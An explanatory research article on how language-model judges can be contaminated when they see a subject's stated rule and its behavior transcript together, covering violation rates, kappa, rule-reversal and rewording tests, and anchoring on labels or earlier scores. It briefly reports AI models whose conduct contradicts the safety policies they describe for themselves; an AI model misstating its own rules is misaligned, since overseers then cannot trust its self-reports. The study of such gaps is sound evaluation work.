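# Contamination of language-model judges that see a stated rule and a behavior transcript together

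## What does the judge do, and what counts as contamination?

Researchers now often use large language models to grade or label large amounts of text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had models compare chatbot answers, and GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Such a judge can check whether a subject, meaning a person or an AI model under study, follows the rule it claims to follow. The judge gets the subject's statement of the rule and a record of what the subject did, and looks for violations.

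The risk is that the record changes what the judge takes the rule to mean. The judge may stretch the rule until the actions fit it, or tighten it until they break it, and in both cases the count of violations stops measuring the distance between a fixed rule and the subject's conduct. The name for this error is contamination. Industrial psychologists have long used the related term "criterion contamination". SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the case of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions at work. The known score may sway the rating as much as the employee's real ability does. (The "data contamination" of machine learning is something else: test questions leaking into a model's training data.)

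### The coding task

A researcher first asks the subject for its rule, and the subject's free-text answer is the stated rule. The researcher then puts the subject through a series of situations and records what it does in a transcript. Next, the judge marks each action as a violation or not. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of scorable actions, which are the actions the rule covers.

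Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, ran a version of this on four AI models. Each model described its safety policy for 45 categories of harmful request, and Mittal compared the descriptions with the model's responses to benchmark prompts. The resulting score is the complement of a violation rate:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{prompts where prediction and behavior match}}{\text{prompts for which the rule yields a prediction}}$$

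The average across categories ranged from 0.245 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.80 for o4-mini. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to refuse every request for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when a prompt asked for one.

A case like that requires almost no interpretation. Mittal's questions pushed the models towards testable answers (one asks for a list of exceptions, or the word "none"), and "always, no exceptions" has few possible meanings. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, left even less to interpret, because each model's answer was the name of a single attribute, such as "safety". Their models chose between two options, such as two drugs with different grades for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression on each model's earlier choices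 estimated which attribute drove them, and the named attribute matched that estimate 61% of the time. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) leaves out the content of the promise and has a judge score only how firmly an agent commits to compliance, from 1 to 5. Every agent scored at least 4 in every run, so the gap between saying and doing was simply the rate of non-compliance, which ranged from 2.9% to 6.2% of runs depending on the model.

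Free text is harder to turn into code, because code needs a definite cutoff and somebody has to supply one if the description is loose. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, had GPT-4 work out which colored shapes counted as "wudsy", an invented word, and write down the rule it was using. They turned the written rules into Python code, and for the simpler rules the code reproduced 96.3% of GPT-4's labels. But in the earlier experiment they built on, human participants also described their rules, and their descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying.

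A language-model judge often receives the rule and the transcript together in a single request, or "joint call". *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether chatbots keep to an assigned role, gives its judge the role specification and the full conversation so far. The judges in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) classify how a simulated pupil broke its assigned knowledge profile, and they see the profile, the conversation, a codebook and a human's earlier note of a potential violation. In both projects the researchers wrote the rules, so the judges did not have to interpret a subject's own loose wording. Neither paper describes a run in which the judge interprets the rule without the transcript, so the effect of the joint call remains unmeasured in both.

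### Two decisions in one verdict

A verdict of "violation" contains a decision about meaning and a decision about fit. The judge has to settle what the rule requires, permits and exempts, which is its reading of the rule, and then whether the actions comply with the rule so read. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, write the verdict as

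$$J(s, T(C))$$

where *C* is the text of the rules, *T* is a way of interpreting them, and *s* is the scenario, the sequence of things the agent observed and did. *T* turns the text into a reading, and *J* compares that reading with the scenario. A one-word verdict gives the value of *J* and leaves *T* unknown.

Suppose a shopper states the rule "I choose the cheaper item unless it is clearly worse" and then chooses one item from each of ten pairs of products. In six pairs, the shopper takes the cheaper item, which has a customer rating at least as high as the other's, so these choices clearly follow the rule. In the other four, the shopper takes the more expensive item, and the cheaper item's rating is lower by 1.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 stars.

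| Reading of "clearly worse" | Gaps the exception covers | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a full star lower | 1.5 | 3 | 30% |
| Any lower rating | 1.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 1 | 10% |
| Judge ignores the exception | none | 4 | 40% |

The rate varies by a factor of four even though the rule and the transcript are the same in every row. Only the pair with equal ratings is a violation in every row.

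Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, and the shopper's phrase has both. "Worse" is ambiguous because it has several distinct meanings, such as lower customer ratings or poorer durability, while "clearly" is vague because its one meaning has no sharp cutoff. They worry that a language model will pick one legitimate interpretation and return it as though the text had settled the matter. They add that spelling out definitions helps more with ambiguity than with vagueness, since any definition leaves borderline cases. Two coders can agree on what "clearly" means and still disagree about whether half a star is enough, and it is then hard to tell whether they disagree about the rule's meaning or about whether the behavior fits it. For counting violations, it is simplest to treat the cutoff as part of the rule's interpretation,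 because the cutoff should stay the same from one subject to the next.

### The counterfactual test

Contamination occurs when seeing how the subject behaved changes how the judge reads a fixed rule. The test is whether the judge would put the cutoff for "clearly worse" somewhere else if the rule's text and the ten pairs stayed the same and only the shopper's picks changed. Suppose the judge requires a full-star gap in ratings for a shopper who always bought the cheaper item, but counts any lower rating as clearly worse for a shopper who kept buying the more expensive one. The judge is then contaminated, because the second shopper's choices moved the cutoff.

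In the notation of He and colleagues, *T* should not depend on the actions in *s*. Their own formalism does not assume that it stays fixed: it has each judge model draw an interpretive strategy from a distribution *Q* that may vary with the scenario as well as with the rules. Splitting the scenario into the situation and the subject's actions gives a compact definition. Contamination is present when

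$$Q(T \mid \text{rule}, \text{situation}, \text{actions}) \neq Q(T \mid \text{rule}, \text{situation}, \text{other actions}).$$

Distributions matter here because judges are noisy. The same judge with the same prompt may use a full star on one run and half a star on the next, and no feature of the transcript explains the difference. To reduce this noise, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, repeated every model call five times and averaged the results. Averaging doesn't remove a shift that the actions cause, because that shift recurs on every run.

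A judge may also be equally strict with everyone. If it always requires a two-star gap before it calls anything "clearly worse", it gives the shopper 4 violations. That count may well be too high, but the judge would have read the rule the same way whatever the shopper did. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) treats strictness as a property to measure separately, and attributes it mainly to the content of the rubric (the judge's scoring instructions) and less to the choice of judge model. Constant strictness is a calibration error, and it distorts comparisons between groups of subjects differently from an error that varies with the subject's behavior.

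Some uses of the transcript are harmless and even necessary. Suppose an AI agent has the rule "I back up the file before I edit it". The rule's wording doesn't identify the file, but a transcript that shows the agent working on a single spreadsheet does. "The file" refers to that spreadsheet whether or not the agent backed it up, so the agent's actions have not contaminated the reading. But if the folder held two spreadsheets and the judge chose one because it had a backup, the reading would fail the test.

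Lawyers also use context to interpret rules, but they do so openly, following established canons that tell them to construe a text as a whole. Liao and colleagues argue that context affects judge models' readings without any such explicit step. They gave models the same scenario and rule, presenting the rule either alone or in a set of 57. Where verdicts on a rule shifted, the models were nearly always more lenient with the larger set. Because the experiment varied the neighboring rules and not the subject's conduct, it does not demonstrate contamination. It does make contamination more plausible, by suggesting that a model's reading of a rule can change with whatever else is in the prompt.

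Zheng and colleagues found a closer case in 2023. GPT-4 could solve an elementary math problem when they posed it separately, but it misjudged other models' answers to the same problem after reading them. On ten math questions, each graded in two orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt. The answers it was judging had displaced a standard that it could otherwise produce. The parallel is loose, because "clearly worse" has no right answer the way a math problem does.

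People who write grading criteria call a related effect criteria drift. *RubricCraft* (2026) recounts that the researchers behind the EvalGen tool reported that users need criteria to grade outputs, and that grading the outputs changes the criteria. This can be progress for someone developing a rubric, who is free to revise the criteria, but the judge is not entitled to revise the subject's rule.

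Behavior can be evidence of what a person means by a rule, as a defender of the joint call could argue. If the shopper keeps paying more to avoid a drop of 0.2 stars, it is reasonable to guess that this shopper considers 0.2 stars a clear drop. But a judge that lets every action redefine the rule will never find a violation, so it can't be used to find out whether people keep their rules. Evidence about what the shopper means by "clear" would have to come from somewhere else, such as a follow-up question before the shopping starts.

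### Charitable, condemning and literal readings

A reading of the rule is charitable if the judge chooses or stretches it to make the observed actions comply, and condemning if the judge does so to make them violate the rule. Either kind of reading can be literal, meaning that it keeps to the rule's words, or loose.

An example from *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) shows why that assumption fails. A rule bans shoes in an apartment, and its purpose is to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule without defeating its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with very dirty feet follows the wording but defeats the purpose. Nunes and colleagues presented cases like these to 115 people and several language models, and both text and purpose influenced the verdicts of the people and of every model.

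A judge can also depart from the wording of the shopper's rule in either direction. Ignoring the exception condemns, while accepting any lower rating excuses, because it drops the word "clearly". Cutoffs of half a star (2 violations), a full star, or two stars (4 violations) all fit the wording, so a judge that picks among them according to the result is being charitable or condemning while remaining literal. A broad reading can also go in either direction. He et al. found that five judge models leaned overall towards broad interpretations, but reading a prohibition broadly catches more conduct, whereas reading an exception broadly lets more through.

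So nobody can tell whether a reading is charitable from the reading alone. "Any lower rating" is a charitable reading if the judge adopted it because this shopper needed it, but only a lenient one if the judge applies it to everyone.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually check a judge against a human, ideally a blinded coder, from whom they withhold information that could bias the coding. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which the two agree, and it flatters. Suppose coder A applies the full-star reading to the shopper's ten pairs and flags 3, while coder B accepts any lower rating and flags 1, which A has flagged too. They agree on 8 pairs out of 10. Most pairs carry no flag from either coder, however, so two people flagging pairs at random at the same rates would agree quite often as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

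$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from the label frequencies alone. Both coders would flag the same pair by chance with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and both would pass it with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so $p_e$ = 0.66 and kappa is 0.14 / 0.34, or about 0.41. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A judge that never flagged anything would have a kappa of 0 with coder A, even though they would agree on 7 pairs out of 10.

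Krippendorff's alpha is instead defined in terms of disagreement, as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two coders and missing codes. For the two coders of the shopper, alpha is also 0.41.

Correcting for chance agreement can change how reliable a judge appears. Zheng and colleagues reported 80% raw agreement, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.6 when the choice is between two equally common answers. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of AI agents under banking conduct rules, two LLM judges labeled the agents' messages, and the author coded 100 episodes without seeing the judges' labels. Kappa was no higher than 0.09 for messages that misrepresented the status of a request, and the author declined to interpret that category.

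A high kappa does not rule out contamination. If the human coder saw the transcript before deciding what "clearly worse" meant, both coders may agree because they interpreted the rule to fit the transcript in the same way.

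## Does the verdict follow the rule or only the behavior?

A judge can also agree with a human coder without using the rule. A researcher can test for this by editing the rule and keeping the transcript the same. Suppose the shopper who took the cheaper item in six of ten pairs had stated a simpler rule, "I always choose the cheaper item". The judge should report four violations. Replacing the rule with "I always choose the more expensive item" should flip all ten verdicts and produce six violations. Replacing the original rule with "I never choose the more expensive item" should leave the verdicts unchanged, because the two rules mean the same thing.

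A judge has to pass both the rewording test and the opposite-rule test. A judge that always flags extravagance would flag the four expensive purchases under every version of the rule. It would give the right count for the original rule and pass the rewording test, so only the opposite rule would expose it. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit to the rule would pass the opposite-rule test but fail the rewording test.

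Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this logic in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Invariance is the share of verdicts that stay the same when an edit preserves what matters, and sensitivity is the share that change when an edit alters it. They prove that neither number limits the other, so one can't be inferred from the other. Their seven judges, which decided whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, had an invariance of 0.945 and a sensitivity of only 0.319. Because Chen and colleagues edited the claims and not the criterion, their figures don't show how judges react to an edited rule, but the argument for testing both invariance and sensitivity applies there as well.

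### Reversing the criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the grading criteria in HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations for which clinicians wrote case-specific criteria. They sampled 1,000 conversations with answers from two chatbots, Gemma and LLaMA. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote a reversed version of each criterion, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. The judge then decided whether the unchanged answer met each version. Its verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

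In nearly all the failures, the judge decided that the answer met neither the criterion nor its opposite. This happened in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the LLaMA pairs. Based on the published counts, if the judge had accepted each version of a criterion as often as it did but the two verdicts had been unrelated, they would have differed in about 17.0% of the Gemma pairs and 32.7% of the LLaMA pairs. The actual rates were almost exactly the same, so even the reversals give little reason to think that the judge responded to the change.

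There are several reasons not to generalize from this result. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model. Since a model wrote the reversed criteria, some may not be exact opposites of the originals, so an answer can fail both. For example, if one version requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor and the other requires it to advise against seeing one, an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both, and the judge is right to reject it twice. The models also ran at a temperature of 1.0, which lets outputs vary between runs, and the study has no baseline of identical reruns to measure that variation.

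In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that satisfied it and one that violated it. The judge accepted the satisfying answer and rejected the violating one in 37.7% of 493 pairs. It did the reverse in another 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. So the judge was bad at tracking both the behavior and the rule.

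Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the chatbot's answer. On criteria held back from training, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two verdicts, 0.5 for guessing) ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which chatbot had written the answers. Words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and if the wording reveals which ones, even a perfect judge's verdicts are partly predictable. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this and ran the reversal experiments to avoid this problem. Stated rules also vary in difficulty, since "I never buy on impulse" is easier to break than "I rarely buy on impulse".

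### Newer judges under a changed rule

No experiment repeats the HealthBench reversal with one of today's leading models as the judge. But several recent experiments change the rule while keeping the behavior fixed, and they suggest that the judge's size and the chance to reason before answering both strongly affect whether its verdict follows the rule.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest test of whether verdicts follow the rule. It crosses two rules with two scenarios so that each scenario breaks one rule and complies with the other. One rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90. Keeping data for 400 days then violates the first rule and satisfies the second, while keeping it for 30 days does the opposite. Neither the rule alone nor the scenario alone predicts the correct verdict,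 so the judge has to compare the numbers in both. When an 8-billion-parameter judge had to answer with a single token, it got all four rule-scenario combinations right in none of the 200 sets. Random guessing would do so in 6.25% of sets. When the same model reasoned step by step first, it got all four right in about three quarters of a subsample of 40 sets.

Sadhu and colleagues also tested a guard model (a small model that screens text for violations) designed to apply whatever policy the user supplies. When they replaced the rule that a scenario violated with one permitting the same conduct, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. It still correctly identified the position of the governing clause more than 90% of the time, so a judge's citing the right rule doesn't show that it applied the rule.

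Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), who developed the guard, had found the same weakness in its competitors. In *LPG*, they deleted from the policy only the rule that a conversation violated, which should have changed the verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B's verdict changed to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when the model reasoned first. The verdict changed in 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies.

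In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on larger commercial models, using images. They paired the same image with policies that allow it and policies that block it, and gave credit only if a model got both verdicts right. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. When each verdict counted separately, their accuracies rose to 74.2%, 67.8% and 57.3%. People reached 89%. Each prompt combined seven policies, and the models had to recognize details in a picture, so the task was harder than applying one sentence to a written record. But the gap between the two ways of scoring matters here, because ordinary accuracy can hide a judge that gives the same verdict under opposite rules.

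Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote policies of about 20 rules each for *SafePyramid* and asked models which rules a text conversation had violated. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models they tested, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases. That fell to 35.3% when the policies contained exceptions and conditions that changed how other rules applied. An exact match over 20 rules is a strict test, and a judge of self-stated rules usually has only a few to consider. But such rules often contain exceptions ("unless it is clearly worse"), and the drop suggests that even a strong judge will make mistakes on them.

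A judge may neglect a rule that conflicts with its existing beliefs. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines judges that grade answers against a reference answer supplied in the prompt. When the researchers swapped in a reference that contradicted the judge's beliefs, the judge often disregarded it. When the swapped reference agreed with those beliefs, accuracy was almost the same as with the original. If rules work like reference answers, a judge will apply "I tell the truth" more faithfully than "I lie whenever it saves time".

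### Rewording the rule without changing it

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran both sides of the test on transcripts of AI agents. Judges read a transcript and a six-part safety policy, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The policy covered matters such as helping with illegal acts and sharing user data without authorization. The researchers varied only the policy.

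The researchers first had a model reword the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the force of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, the default verdict and the implied threshold of risk. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points preserved. On the first attempt 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

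Because judges are noisy, a raw count of flips would exaggerate the effect of rewording. Weng and colleagues therefore ran the identical prompt three times, at the temperature setting that allows the least variation, and subtracted the disagreement between those runs. For a rewording *w*, the excess flip rate is

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(w) = P_{\text{flip}}(w) - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

where $P_{\text{flip}}(w)$ is the probability that the verdict changes when the reworded policy replaces the original, and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the probability that two identical runs disagree. The subtraction matters most for GPT-5.4-mini. Rewording flipped roughly 8% of its verdicts, but 6.8% flipped with no edit at all, which leaves an excess of about 1%.

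| Judge | Identical reruns | Excess, all equivalent rewrites | Excess, exception moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues' results include an excess of 10.4% from an equivalent rewrite, for Gemini 3 Flash when the rewrite restructured sentences, for example from active to passive. This is higher than the 9.1% they report as the largest. These figures exclude the many Gemini answers that the researchers could not parse. Swapping in synonyms had the smallest effect on every judge.

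For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, moving the exceptions to the front was the most disruptive change. One clause in the study reads "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The rewrite puts the permission to share with verified authorization before the prohibition on sharing without it. This order may make the permission more prominent, but the rule permits nothing new. In one case an agent had refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe under the original policy and on every rerun, but safe when the exception came first, even though the exception was irrelevant to the case. Here the rewording seems to have corrected a mistake. An excess flip shows that wording influenced the verdict, but not which verdict was wrong.

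The test also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and only one of the 516 flips across the five judges went from safe to unsafe. The judges clearly respond to the policy, but it is less certain how closely they read it. The strict version also included an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient version included one to lean towards "safe". A judge could have followed that instruction and paid little attention to the rest. A subject's own rule rarely comes with such an instruction.

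GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier-scale judge in the study, had no excess flips and responded to the lenient policy in the right direction every time. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile because 31% of its flips were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred under equivalent rewrites in cases human labelers had found clear. The share for the four smaller judges ranged from 18% to 43%. But this measure does not subtract the rerun baseline. In the 200-item samples, 100 of the 150 items with clarity labels were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning. If flips were scattered evenly, 40% of them would count as unreasonable (2/3 × 3/5). The 31% is therefore better evidence that the judge is noisy, even on some clear cases, than that rewording sways it.

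Han and Kim (2026) found in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* that a rule's grammatical form can also change the verdict. They tested 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, each phrased as a plain requirement, a double negative, a condition and a rule with an exception. The first two forms are equivalent, as are the last two. Six low-cost models gave conflicting verdicts on equivalent forms in 11% to 15% of cases, a figure that includes ordinary run-to-run noise. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model run as a reference, did so in at most 3.5% of the constructed test cases, though some of its answers were missing and a Claude model had drafted all the materials.

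In one of their examples of such an error, a Korean criterion required that the counselor not finish the final turn without summarizing. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked it as violated and explained that the counselor had summarized. The model had described the behavior correctly but reversed the rule. The numbers on a rating scale can also matter. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), researchers renumbered the levels of a scoring scale but kept their definitions, and agreement fell or stayed level in all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

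### When the subject writes the rule

A judge that ignores the stated rule still produces a violation rate, but the rate measures how much the judge disapproves of the behavior. Someone who says "I lie when it suits me" and then lies has kept the rule, yet such a judge would report a violation. The error is easy to miss because most people state respectable rules, and behavior that breaks those rules is usually behavior the judge disapproves of anyway. Its verdicts may therefore agree with those of human coders. The error would show up with subjects who state unusual rules or openly admit to conduct the judge dislikes, and these are the subjects a researcher studying hypocrisy most needs to score correctly.

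Sensitivity to wording causes a different problem. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge and its rubric as a single measuring instrument, so changing the rubric changes the instrument. Even for the most stable of the six rubric-writing methods it compares, the average rank correlation between judges' scores under original and paraphrased rubrics was 0.70. When each subject supplies its own rule, the judge in effect measures each subject with a separate instrument.

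The resulting errors may differ systematically between the groups being compared. If so, a larger sample would reduce the noise but not the bias. For example, if one AI model usually lists its exceptions first and another lists them last, any effect of exception placement would look like a difference in how well the two models follow their stated rules. The same could happen when comparing people, who might write one loose sentence, with AI models, which might write a structured policy. An excess flip rate of 9% is large enough to matter when two groups differ by only a few points, even though the error in the violation rate may be smaller than nine points because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

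A researcher also can't settle the matter by picking a judge that did well in someone else's test, and has to check the judge on the rules that the subjects wrote. When Weng and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from having the smallest excess among the four small judges to the largest.

Neither kind of failure is contamination, since these experiments mostly hold the actions fixed and change the rule. A judge that ignores the rule has no reading for the actions to distort, though its verdicts may look as if they came from a reading that condemns the actions. A judge that misreads double negatives may do so in the same way for every subject. Sadhu and colleagues varied both the rule and the behavior, but their rules used numerical thresholds that left nothing to interpret, and they recorded only verdicts. None of these studies used rules that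 the subjects had stated for themselves, and none compared showing the judge the rule and behavior together with having it interpret the rule before seeing the behavior.

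## Does showing the judge more change its verdict on the same item?

Editing the rule shows whether the judge uses it. To test whether the judge also reacts to other things in the prompt, a researcher can have it grade the same item twice, once with only the grading instructions (the "blind" judgment) and once with further material added (the "informed" judgment). Because the item doesn't change, any difference between the verdicts comes from the judge, apart from the noise that identical reruns would also show. Clinical trials use the same logic when they keep assessors from knowing which treatment a patient received.

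A test for contamination would show the judge the same stated rule with and without the transcript. The existing experiments instead add labels, earlier scores, past cases, warnings about consequences, or other agents' answers. Most record only verdicts, so they can show that the added material changes a judge's verdict on a fixed item, but not that it changes how the judge reads a rule.

### Other agents' answers

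In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) applied the design to AI agents that read one another's answers. An agent first answered a question alone, then saw scripted statements from six named people and answered again. The six either all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. Judges rated the truthfulness of the agent's second answer from 1 to 5, once without the six statements and once with them.

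The blind rating is necessary because the statements changed the agent's answers too. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each answer endorsed the wrong claim. The average was 14.2% when the agent saw no statements and 32.6% after it saw six wrong ones. If only informed judges had rated the answers, a drop in the ratings could have come from worse answers or the judges' reaction to the statements.

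Guerra and colleagues took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Four small open-weight models wrote the answers and also served as judges, each giving 36,000 informed ratings per benchmark. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini judged the TruthfulQA answers only. A statistical model then separated each judge's reaction from the quality of the answers. For answer *i* and judge *j*, the score underlying an informed rating is

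$$\mu_{ij} = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the answer, $\beta_j$ is the judge's severity, and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply the judge tells good answers from bad. The value of $d_i$ is +1 if all six people were right, 0 if they split and −1 if all were wrong. Blind ratings lack the last term. A positive $\gamma_j$ means the judge rates the same answer higher next to correct statements and lower next to wrong ones, and a negative $\gamma_j$ means the reverse.

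| Judge | $\gamma$ on TruthfulQA | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 | +0.607 to +0.668 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 | −0.037 to +0.022 |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 | −0.163 to −0.030 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 | −0.230 to −0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 | −0.304 to −0.169 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 | −0.359 to −0.295 |

Mistral's value means that six correct statements nearly doubled the odds (a factor of $e^{0.637}$, about 1.9) that it would rate an unchanged answer above any given point on the scale, and six wrong statements nearly halved them. The estimates for the two OpenAI models come from separate fits, so only their signs can be compared with the others. On the other two benchmarks, Mistral's estimate stayed positive, Gemma's and Llama's stayed negative, and Qwen's became positive.

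$\gamma$ can't show that Mistral follows the crowd and Gemma resists it, because the statistical model doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the six people. A negative value might instead reflect a contrast effect, in which a mediocre answer looks better next to six false ones. The statistical model also has no term for a judge that becomes stricter whenever it sees a discussion of any kind, because $d$ is zero for a split group.

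If transcripts also shift judges' violation codes in opposite directions, no standard correction will work for all judges, and averaging a panel may hide the effect without removing it. Blinding wouldn't make the judges interchangeable, because the four open-weight judges agreed poorly even without the six statements (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.235).

More material can also make a judge better. When Guerra and colleagues had the open-weight judges rate answers known to be correct, the judges gave a 4 or 5 in 73.3% of cases, and in 97.5% when the prompt included the correct answer for reference. A gap between blind and informed verdicts shows that the material had an effect, but not which verdict is right. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) used several benchmarks to measure the harm done by withholding material that a judge needs.

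### Labels, earlier scores and expected results

The added material can be as short as a label. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed five small open-weight judges two summaries of the same document and asked which was better. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality. The researchers varied only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional summarizing program. Prompts had no labels, the labels one way round, the labels swapped, or an impressive but meaningless badge instead. In a fifth condition, the judge gave a verdict under swapped labels and then saw the labels corrected.

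After the correction, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. A procedure called Proof-Before-Preference reduced this to between 5% and 22%. The judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It can't edit these notes and must base its scores and verdict on them alone. When the judges went through the same criteria without locking any notes, they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts.

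These percentages are hard to interpret. The judges were never asked for a second verdict without being shown something new, so some of the changes may come from asking twice, especially when the two summaries are almost equivalent. The paper has no confidence intervals. Its main measure of anchoring is the fraction of verdict movement that went toward the label, which can reach its maximum of 1 even if very few verdicts moved. Under swapped labels, that fraction was about zero for judges with the ordinary prompt, which is odd if they were simply following labels.

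The locking procedure is still relevant because it resembles making a judge commit to a reading of a rule before it gives a verdict. But the judge wrote its notes with the labels in the prompt, so the labels could have influenced the notes before locking prevented further changes.

Earlier verdicts can influence a judge too. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also presented the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier version's score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the passing mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text. Over 192,000 calls, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw it. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points and its pass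 rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.41 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed.

A judge that treats an earlier score as a competent review has some reason to move towards it, but then an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's most likely first digit went from 5 to 4 almost regardless of which earlier score it saw. On a summarization text, higher earlier scores did produce higher new ones. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score, since the attempt number always came with it. The 192,000 calls all concern the same 20 texts, so they provide less evidence than 192,000 independent calls would. Kapetanovic and colleagues allow for this by computing their intervals from the texts rather than the calls.

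Their second experiment is closer to coding violations. GPT-4.1 sorted human-labeled messages from a campaign-compliance system into compliant, drifting and prohibited. For 219 messages, the researchers compared its verdicts with and without a false label that the prompt presented as an earlier judgment. The false label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, and GPT-4.1 switched to it for 17 of the 167 messages it had sorted correctly without it. A warning to disregard the metadata eliminated the loss of accuracy. The same warning didn't reduce the drop in numerical scores on the one text where the researchers tried it. Scores fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without.

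Transcripts often contain earlier verdicts of this kind. A user may complain that an agent broke its promise, or the agent may say that it complied. Researchers sometimes add their own, as in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, where the judges saw a human's note of a potential violation before classifying it. Removing such remarks usually loses no information about what the subject did.

A judge may rely on a record instead of checking the evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), some judges with access to a faulty record missed problems they had caught from the documents alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four judges again caught most of the problems they had missed, but their false alarms also returned. The experiment used only 24 pairs of documents, so it is suggestive at best.

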